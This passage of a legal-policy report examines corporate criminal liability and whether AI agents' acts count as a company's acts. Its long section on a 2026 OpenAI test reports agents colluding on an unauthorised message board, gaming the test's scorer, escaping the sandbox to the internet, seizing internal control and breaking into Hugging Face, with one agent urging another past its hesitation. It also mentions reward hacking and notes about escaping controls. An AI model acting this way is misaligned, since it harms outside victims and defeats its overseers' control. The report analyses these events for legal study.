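But the advocacy group Public Citizen, a critic of these agreements, found 38 instances in which the department brought a new criminal case against a company that had already signed one. Progressive Charlestown's *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019) reports that the department punished a breach in only seven of those instances and fully prosecuted only three companies: UBS, Barclays and Aibel Group. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) concludes that the agreements do not prevent companies from offending again.

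Those 38 cases show that some companies reoffend and that prosecutors are reluctant to punish them for it, but not that convictions work better. A jury convicted PG&E after the San Bruno explosion, and the company was still on probation when its equipment started the Camp Fire in California in 2018. It pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. To judge the agreements, we need to compare companies that signed them with similar companies that were convicted.

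*Crime and Punishment*, a study of how federal prosecutions of companies end, compares companies that made deferred prosecution agreements with companies that pleaded guilty, and finds mixed results. Companies with agreements later had less crime punished by the Justice Department and less accounting misconduct punished by the SEC. Companies that pleaded guilty to financial crimes were also more likely to have weak internal controls afterwards. But companies with agreements were more likely to break regulations later.

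The favourable results may be misleading for two reasons. Prosecutors tend to offer agreements to companies that cooperate, which might have behaved better anyway. The study also counts crimes that the Justice Department punished, so if the department is lenient with companies that have signed agreements, as Public Citizen's figures suggest, those companies will look more law-abiding than they are.

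Some agreements also require the company to pay for an independent monitor, who checks whether it has reformed. *Out of Site Out of Mind*, a study of these monitors, describes the government's approach as seemingly ad hoc, with successive administrations changing the policy.

The size of the penalty matters too. Haugh and McCartney (2024), in *DPA Discounts*, examined more than ten years of foreign bribery settlements and found that prosecutors consistently discounted the fines. In Arlen's model, a discount is useful if the company earns it by monitoring its staff and reporting what it finds. A discount that every company can expect only makes bribery cheaper. Coffee thinks the present system too often produces discounts of this second kind, because it rewards companies for compliance programmes that have already failed, while few companies report their own crimes.

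Coffee would give agreements only to companies that turn themselves in and identify every officer or employee who took part in the crime or knew about it. That would make the discount depend on something prosecutors can check. But a company whose employees each knew only a harmless part of what was happening would have no culprits to name, so it could not honestly meet the condition.

### Whether it matters whose guilt counts

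None of this research directly tests the attribution rule. The employers Johnson studied faced penalties that required no guilty individual. The American companies in the research on settlements were all subject to respondeat superior, so comparing them can't show what would have happened under a narrower rule. The studies of "laws" in the Campbell review covered matters such as strict liability for toxic waste and tighter restrictions on insider trading.

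The theoretical case for a broad rule is fairly strong. ProMarket, a website about economics and competition, describes a model by Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser of how countries should balance corporate and individual liability. They argue that if only the board or senior management can make a company guilty, the company and its shareholders can escape sanctions for crimes committed lower down, which weakens deterrence. But Arlen's earlier work implies that a broad rule helps only if it also rewards monitoring and reporting. Otherwise, holding a company liable for more of its employees' crimes gives it more reason not to look for them.

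The practical effect may also be smaller than either side expects, because companies already face other penalties. Even under England's identification doctrine, a company faced civil claims and regulatory penalties for what its junior employees did. A broader attribution rule adds the threat of a criminal case. Khanna, in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation*, found little reason to think that corporate criminal liability deters much beyond what corporate civil liability already does. Arlen disagrees, saying in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime* that criminal prosecution of companies is still needed.

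One study, by the economist Stefan Zeume (2017), comes close to testing the effect of a change in the law. It examined British companies after Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, which made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery. Those with business in highly corrupt countries lost market value, and their sales there later grew more slowly than those of foreign competitors. Investors and managers evidently took the Act seriously. Sales growth could have slowed because the companies stopped paying bribes or because they became wary of those countries altogether. The Act also redefined bribery and applied to conduct around the world, so the results can't be attributed to the new corporate offence alone.

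There is not yet comparable evidence on the recent British reforms, and no study seems to have measured the effect of the senior manager test. Companies may have changed their behaviour as a precaution, even without prosecutions, but the test began to apply to all UK companies at the same time, so there is no obvious group to compare them with.

The offence of failing to prevent fraud offers a better opportunity, because it applies only to large companies. It covers a company with 260 employees and a turnover of £40 million, but not one with 240 employees, the same turnover and few assets. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the limits, much as Johnson compared employers on either side of $40,000. They would have to allow for other rules that use similar limits, and for small companies that adopt anti-fraud procedures because their large customers insist.

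They would also need to choose carefully what to count. If the offence works as intended, companies above the limit will look harder for fraud and find more of it, so reported fraud could rise at first even as actual fraud fell. Customers' losses would be a better measure than the number of reported frauds, though the figures would still leave out customers who never learn that they have been cheated.

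## Whether an AI agent's act counts as the company's

Corporate liability can deter a company only if a court can convict the company. English and American law attribute the acts and states of mind of people to a company, and an AI agent is not legally a person. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that forbid giving AI legal personhood (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026).

Existing law can deal with someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime. Courts have long treated a person who sends poison through an unsuspecting messenger as the poisoner, and an AI agent can take the messenger's place. The hard case is when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody at the company wanted it.

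### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake hard enough to avoid it. Uber had designed it not to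 apply emergency braking if this would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. According to the NTSB's full report, the company could check afterwards how its drivers had behaved, but rarely did.

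The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer said the crash was "not a question of if but when" and blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone.

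Arizona's law probably made the case against Uber difficult because, like the Model Penal Code, it requires someone senior to have been involved in most felonies before a company can be convicted of them. Vasquez, the driver, was too junior, and when a company rarely checks on its drivers, there is little evidence that anyone senior knew what the drivers were doing. Her rank would not have mattered under the federal rule of respondeat superior.

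No rule of attribution could have applied to the software. A human driver who saw a pedestrian for five seconds and never braked would probably face charges. Uber's system detected the pedestrian for that long and did not brake, but the law could not treat this as anyone's negligent driving. If the car had been empty, a prosecutor would have had only engineers and managers to consider.

Even so, the NTSB found serious faults in how Uber ran its tests, and such findings can support a case under a law based on organisational fault. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law, a prosecutor could have argued that Uber's management of the tests was grossly negligent, without proving the mental state of anyone or anything in the car. The gap is therefore wider for crimes such as fraud and computer hacking, which require knowledge or intent.

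### Treating software as part of the company's mind

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, proposes closing the gap by changing what counts as the company. He starts from a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers counted it as part of his mind.

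Diamantis argues that a company's computers can play a part in its thinking, so the law should sometimes treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, he warns, companies will become harder to hold liable as they replace employees with software. In a later article, "Employed Algorithms" (2023), he limits this liability to algorithms that a company substantially controls and from which it substantially benefits. The company would answer for such an algorithm as it would for an employee.

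Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who could do business but were not legal persons. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who gave a slave a fund to manage was liable for the slave's deals, in full if he had ordered them and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. But this rule determined who paid a debt, while a criminal court also has to decide who is to blame.

Diamantis's approach easily establishes the actus reus in the case of the debt collector whose AI agents demand money that nobody owes. The company runs the agents and keeps the money, so the demand letters count as its own acts. The mens rea is harder to establish, because nothing in the system detected that the debts were false. Even if we treat the company as intending whatever its agents decided, it intended only to demand payment, as any debt collector does, and not to deceive anyone.

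The result would be different if one AI agent had flagged the records as unreliable and another had sent the letters anyway, because the warning would then have been in the company's extended mind. A court would still have to decide whether one agent's knowledge and another's act can together amount to dishonesty when the agents never shared the information, and courts have mostly refused to draw that conclusion about two employees. Treating AI systems like employees would also reproduce the main unfairness of respondeat superior, since a company that had tested its system thoroughly would be as guilty as one that had not.

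### Judging the people behind the software

In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, and that a law which depends on intention could let people escape liability by using AI. They think the law should instead judge the people and companies behind a program by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. The law could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do.

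They defend this by appealing to the purpose of mens rea. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or was reckless about its truth. This rule exists so that journalists are not afraid to discuss public affairs. Fear of a lawsuit cannot silence a chatbot that invents a crime, so there is less reason to give its maker the same protection.

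This works well for compensation. A court would ask whether the debt collector took reasonable steps to check its debts before the AI agents demanded payment, and the collector probably did not. The argument is much weaker for serious crimes. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. The software has no liberty at stake, but its managers do if they are also on trial. A legislature could make it a crime to use AI agents carelessly, but calling that crime fraud would condemn the company for dishonesty that nobody had proved.

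### Reading intention from how a developer trains its system

The theory of systems intentionality might supply the missing intent without a presumption, because Elise Bant already counts automated processes among the systems that reveal a company's purposes. For an AI developer, the relevant system would include what the developer rewards a model for during training, how it tests the model and how it responds to bad test results.

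Suppose a developer rewards a model for completing tasks and learns that it often does so by getting around restrictions. Customers pay more for a higher completion rate, and the developer releases the model unchanged. Getting around restrictions is then a means to profit, much as unsuitable enrolments were for the Australian college that dropped its controls.

The comparison with a recipe is weaker for AI than for a college's enrolment procedure. A cook knows roughly what the steps will produce, but a developer chooses what to reward and finds out only later what the model has learned. The developer may also be unable to train out an unwanted behaviour. The first bad result is therefore poor evidence of what the developer intended. If the developer repeatedly tries and fails to remove the behaviour, then releases the model anyway, recklessness describes its state of mind better than intent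 does.

### Punishing the AI system itself

The law could also put the AI system itself on trial. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined this idea in "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" (2019), focusing on harms for which no person is criminally responsible. They argue that it is not absurd, because the law already attributes guilty states of mind to companies and could attribute them to an AI system by similar means. A conviction could express condemnation on the victims' behalf, and the prospect of losing a valuable system might make developers more careful.

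Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decide against punishing AI systems, because it would require radical changes to the law, possibly including some form of legal personhood. They think modest changes to the criminal offences that apply to people, together with wider civil liability, would work better. A court also could not fine an AI system, because it owns nothing. Deleting the system would cost its owner money, which would in effect fine the owner without a court having found the owner at fault.

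### A formula for what a company knows

In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) tries to make the extended corporate mind measurable. He defines a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably the company could establish a fact, using a five-step calculation.

1. List the procedures the company could use to check the fact. A typical one searches the company's files, has a language model summarise the results and then verifies the summary.
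2. Combine the error rates of the search (*r*), the summary (*g*) and the verification (*v*). If the errors are independent, the total error is *ε* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*).
3. Calculate a speed factor, 1/(1 + *T*/*τ*), where *T* is the expected time or cost of the procedure and *τ* is a reference value for that kind of question.
4. Multiply the speed factor by (1 − *ε*) to get the procedure's score, which lies between 0 and 1.
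5. Take the best score among all the procedures. The company knows the fact if this score reaches a threshold *θ*, which depends on the legal standard and on how much is at stake.

Suppose a customer has already paid a debt. The debt collector could check this by having a clerk go through the bank statements or by using an AI search tool. The reference time is one hour.

| | Clerk | AI search tool |
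|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 3 hours | 1 minute |
| Speed factor | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Errors in search, summary and verification | 1% in total | 5%, 2% and 3% |
| Total error | 1% | 9.7% |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.89 |

If the threshold is 0.8, the company does not know about the payment when it has only the clerk, but it does once it has installed the tool.

The error rates have to come from tests, and Perrier would use a cautious estimate instead of the observed rate. For example, if a tool makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, one standard formula gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most 6.9%. A company could keep a certificate of such figures for each procedure and produce it in court.

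Perrier then uses the scores to distinguish several legal states of mind.

- Actual knowledge: the company ran a procedure with a high score and got the answer.
- Constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known: such a procedure was available, but the company did not run it.
- Wilful blindness: the company deliberately avoided a check that was cheap and almost certain to be right. In Perrier's example, a regulator warns a financial firm about patterns that suggest sanctions evasion, and a manager tells staff not to search for them until the next audit.
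- Recklessness: the company relied on a system that it knew was unreliable, or that it had never tested. A carmaker might release a driving system in snow after testing it only on data from sunny weather, although simulations of winter had shown many errors.
- Negligence: the company's systems could establish too few of the facts that matter. Perrier measures this with an index, the weighted share of important facts whose scores reach their thresholds. A company that could establish four out of ten equally important facts would have an index of 0.4.

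The scheme is useful for wilful blindness because it lets an expert witness test the claim that a company could easily have checked. But its numbers depend heavily on choices that nobody has justified. With a reference time of one minute instead of one hour, the AI tool's score falls to 0.45, and the debt collector no longer counts as knowing about the payment. Perrier leaves it to later research to base the thresholds on what regulators do in practice.

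The formula also gives a wrong answer when a company finds something out slowly. Suppose the clerk spends three hours on the bank statements and discovers that the customer has paid. The clerk's procedure still scores only 0.25, so under the formula the company does not have actual knowledge of what its employee has just found out. Perrier could reply that the clerk's note is now quick to look up, but that would mean the time the clerk took was never relevant. A company knows what it has found however long the search took, although the time needed is relevant to whether it should have looked.

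One of Perrier's own examples contains a similar confusion. A manufacturer's monitoring system finds that a medical device is failing at twice the permitted rate, and Perrier concludes that the claim "the device is safe" has a low score. But the score measures only the speed and accuracy of the check, so a reliable check scores well even when it finds that the device is unsafe.

Much of the framework measures what a company ought to have known, which is not enough to prove most serious crimes. It also doesn't measure intent. The debt collector with the AI search tool would have constructive knowledge that its customer had paid, but a prosecutor would still need to prove dishonesty.

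### Following the arrows back to people

Mukherjee and Chang's framework includes a substitute for intent. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other AI agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user had no specific knowledge of the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can argue that CreatorBot is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

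Under their approach, Operational Agency, a court would examine three observable features of each AI system as stand-ins for human states of mind. They call this legal fiction "permeable" because the court is supposed to look through it to the people whose choices gave the system those features. For the debt collector, a court might ask the following questions.

| Feature of the AI system | Stands in for | Question about the debt collector |
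|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Was the goal to collect as much money as possible, or only money that people owed? |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Did the system estimate how likely each debt was to be wrong? |
| Safety architecture | Care | Did anything check a debt before a threat went out? |

The court would then place these features in an Operational Agency Graph, a diagram of how the people, companies and AI systems involved affected one another. It would trace the causes of the harm back through the graph to divide the blame among the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user.

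Suppose that, according to the logs, one AI agent estimated a 40% chance that a debt was wrong, and a second agent then sent a threatening letter because it was set to pursue any debt more likely right than wrong. The letter can be traced back to the second agent, then to its setting, and then to the manager who chose that setting. The manager had accepted that many of the people receiving threats might owe nothing. A prosecutor who started by looking for someone who had read the letter might never have found the manager.

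In this case the graph leads to a person who was reckless in the ordinary sense, so the stand-ins serve as evidence and nobody needs the fiction to prove guilt. Without such a setting, if the managers had simply told the AI agents to collect overdue accounts, the graph would lead to people who were careless at most. A system's goal of collecting money shows that its owner wanted money, but honest debt collectors want money too. The framework therefore seems most useful for negligence and for dividing compensation. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, where liability often does not depend on proving a guilty mind.

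### A tool and not a person

American courts have begun to decide who acts when an AI agent acts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. A trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court refused to restore it.

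The decision depended on how the product worked, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary users criminals.

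The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Ropes & Gray warn that a product whose own servers contact the other site might get a different result. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a company that helps its users enough may at some point become the one acting, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

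The court did not have to consider whether an AI agent's behaviour can show intent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, notes that AI "intent" was irrelevant. The users wanted to go to Amazon, so both the act and the intention were theirs.

If a company runs an AI agent on its own servers and the agent enters a computer that nobody told it to enter, the company could well be the one that accessed the computer, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes corporations. However, the Act also requires the access to be intentional. If the agent is a tool, its act can count as the company's, but a tool has no intention that could be attributed to the company.

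### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, cites the case as a failed attempt and reports that no defendant had yet won with this argument.

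Business groups feared that the Californian bill would also keep out relevant evidence, such as evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Although a developer can't argue that its AI agent acted alone, it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

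The section applies to lawsuits for compensation, including one described in the next section of this report, and does not help a criminal prosecutor. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, according to the committee's analysis. For negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company was careless. For fraud, the plaintiff must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that it meant people to rely on it. A company can still reply that none of its people knew about the false demands, because that denies part of the plaintiff's case rather than blaming the machine.

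## One developer's scattered decisions: the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

California no longer lets a company defend a civil case by blaming its AI agents, but the company can still say that none of its people knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI is in roughly this position. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in as evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

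Several groups of OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs in the preceding six weeks, but not all the same ones. We know an unusual amount about who saw what, though most of it comes from OpenAI.

### Who knew what

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show everything the models could do.

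Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

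OpenAI's technical report shows how much its staff had discovered before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not described any response |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | After an alert, agents using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
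| 5 July | Incident responders | After another alert, signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | Took the system offline and, by the next day, blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | OpenAI has not named them | Nothing new | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the agents, and on 20 July the investigators found evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

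California, which is suing OpenAI, says the company claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI instead says it found out through its own alert and investigation. According to both accounts, no employee knew about the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI also writes that in early July the message board and the significance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". On-call staff had traced the June alert to a message board only eight days before the July compromise came to light, so these leaders were unaware of something their own responders had already found. The statement doesn't cover leaders elsewhere in the company, such as anyone in research who approved the restart.

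### The intent that hacking requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A defendant who meant to use a computer but honestly believed they had permission is not guilty. The Justice Department requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew "the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" at the time of the access (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

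Congress made this requirement stricter in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the part of the Act about obtaining information. The Senate committee wanted to exclude careless and mistaken entry. It described an intentional result as one the person consciously aims at, which is close to what the Model Penal Code calls purpose.

The Act applies recklessness only to damage. Someone who breaks into a computer on purpose and recklessly damages it commits a more serious offence than someone who breaks in and does no damage. Someone who only risks causing a break-in commits neither offence. An OpenAI manager who thought "these agents might attack somebody, but we need the results" would therefore have been reckless but not guilty of hacking under the Act.

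The physical part of the crime is easier to prove against OpenAI. The agents ran on its systems and under its control, unlike the shopping assistant in the Amazon case, which worked through a user's browser. A court could well conclude that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. The prosecution would then have to prove who intended the access.

### Looking for one guilty employee

Respondeat superior requires one employee who committed the whole crime. Some of its conditions are easy to meet here, because the people who made the decisions were doing their jobs, the tests served OpenAI's business, and the employee can be of any rank, even a junior engineer on call. But there is no evidence that any of them intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

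The on-call staff of 27 June look like the best candidates for individual blame because they examined the agents' misbehaviour and let the test continue, but they had found agents moving through OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI has every right to access. The responders of 5 July also found a compromise of one of OpenAI's own systems. The team that saw agents on the internet in May had more relevant knowledge, but using the internet against a test's rules is not the same as breaking into another company.

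OpenAI's investigation also found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated training work. OpenAI has not said whether anyone noticed this at the time. An employee who noticed and then helped to restart the tests would have known of a specific danger to Hugging Face. That knowledge would be strong evidence of recklessness, but not of an intention to break in.

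A prosecutor might also argue wilful blindness, but staff who investigate an alert and misjudge it have not deliberately avoided finding out. An internal message telling them to stop investigating would strengthen that argument, but OpenAI has not published its staff's discussions. As Forlini points out, it also has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. If the prompt had told them to succeed by any means, including on outside systems, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case against whoever wrote it.

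The UK's senior manager test probably does not cover an attack by one American company's agents on another American company. If it did, a prosecutor would have to show that a senior manager had the state of mind required for Britain's basic hacking offence. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, that means intending to gain access and knowing that the access is unauthorised. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its security leaders knew less about the agents than the on-call staff did. The prosecutor would therefore have to build a case against the people least likely to be guilty, whereas the American rule at least covers the people who had seen the message board.

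### Adding up the warnings

Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, OpenAI as a company knew by 7 July that:

- agents had reached the internet against the rules;
- agents were passing messages to one another and moving through the internal network;
- agents had taken control of an internal system;
- the tests ran without some of the usual safeguards;
- the tests were starting again.

OpenAI's account suggests that nobody responsible for the restart had put all of this together. Anyone who had would surely have hesitated. No employee knew that agents were going to attack Hugging Face, so even the employees' combined knowledge does not include that fact. But the combined warnings show that OpenAI knew of a serious risk, which could make it reckless.

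Under Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness, a court might be able to treat OpenAI as knowing that an attack was likely. Bringing the facts together seems to have required little effort, since a shared record of agents' misbehaviour would have done it. Obviousness is harder to show, because it depends on whether other companies would have seen the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. If the leading companies all missed the danger, a court applying the test would tend to excuse all of them, just as P&O benefited from evidence that other shipping lines hadn't seen the danger they faced.

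A finding of collective intent would require combining these pieces of knowledge into an aim. The researchers wanted to measure what the models could do, and the responders wanted to repair a damaged system. Nobody intended to enter Hugging Face, and combining their other intentions does not create an intention to do so.

The trucking cases and the early rulings against PG&E don't fill this gap, because they concerned laws that required companies to act and punished them for indifference. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act instead forbids an intentional act and does not regulate how a developer runs its tests.

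The most obvious European source of a duty could be the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents, but it may not apply here. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these duties begin when a model goes on the market, and most of the hacking was done by an internal research model that was never put on the market. A US federal prosecutor who overcame these obstacles would still face the Justice Department's policy of December 2025, which disfavours charging a company when the evidence would not support charges against an individual.

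### How OpenAI ran its tests

The evidence of organisational fault is much stronger. In May, a team saw agents reach the internet, but OpenAI has not shown that this led to any change before July. The leaders who handled the July compromise either did not hear of the June finding about the message board or did not grasp its significance. Forlini adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

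OpenAI's training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. Axios describes one agent that exploited a weakness to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success. OpenAI says it has corrected the vast majority of such cases it has observed. But it found afterwards that agents in one training run had probed their environment more and more often in ways it had not allowed.

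After the attack, OpenAI tried a review system from its products on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. OpenAI had a reason to remove safeguards that would have stopped the models from showing what they could do. That is a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor, which could raise an alarm without helping or hindering the agents.

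OpenAI was careful in some respects. It had built an isolated environment, its monitoring tools raised alarms, and its staff investigated them. After the incident on 5 July, they took the damaged system offline the same day. Some of the weaknesses the agents used were previously unknown, so a careful company might have missed them too. But OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used while paying too little attention to why the agents kept looking for them. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

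Fisse and Braithwaite proposed judging a company by its reaction. By that standard, OpenAI looks better after 20 July than before. It stopped the test, shut down the family of research models involved and gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. After 5 July, it had restarted the tests in only two days. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

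The law lacks a crime that fits this kind of fault. Britain's corporate manslaughter offence requires a death. The Canadian and Australian rules on combining people's carelessness apply to crimes of negligence, and intentional hacking isn't one. Australia's corporate culture provisions do cover intention, and they may matter in practice because OpenAI's agents also took data from Australian government websites. But the Australian government reads those provisions as still requiring that some employee had the guilty state of mind.

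Bant's theory of systems intentionality does not attribute intent to OpenAI either. The Australian college dropped its controls because unsuitable students brought in money. OpenAI is more like P&O in this respect, because the attack on Hugging Face was not a means to anything the company wanted. OpenAI gained nothing from it, and by the company's own account the agents did not even improve their test scores.

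The UK's failure-to-prevent offences do not cover hacking. They also require a crime by somebody associated with the company, and under the law an AI agent cannot commit a crime. If such an offence did cover hacking by AI agents, the trial would be about whether OpenAI's procedures were reasonable. OpenAI would rely on its isolated environment and its quick repairs, and would have to explain why it thought it was safe to resume on 7 July.

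### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at a Senate hearing in September 2026 replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

He is right about the conduct, and the agents' recorded reasoning strengthens the comparison. One agent described what it was doing to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, until a third told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. If an employee had written such things and carried on, prosecutors would have had the proof of awareness they need. Under respondeat superior, the employee's guilt would also have been attributed to OpenAI.

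But replacing the agent with an employee also adds a person whose state of mind the law recognises, and it is disputed whether anything in an AI agent can take the place of that state of mind. Diamantis's theory of the extended corporate mind would allow this substitution in some cases, because the agents' reasoning took place on OpenAI's systems. No American court has accepted this for a crime of intent. Ohm's test is better as an argument for changing the law than as a description of it. It shows that a company could escape a conviction by having AI agents do work that its employees used to do.

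Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not seek to charge anyone under the Act as it stands. He also doubts that amending it would help, since laws of this kind are meant to be neutral about technology. He seems right about charges on the evidence so far, but his doubt about amendment is less convincing, because a legislature could punish the reckless operation of any automated system that breaks into computers, and the law would not need to mention AI.

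Others have identified the same obstacle. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Sokhansanj points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may have to act (*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026).

OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended and came from their attempts to complete the test. This is a good defence against a charge of intentional hacking, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI ran the test carelessly, which is closer to what the state of California alleges.

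### Subpoenas and lawsuits

State officials have relied mainly on civil law, and no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees with a crime. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The records included notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

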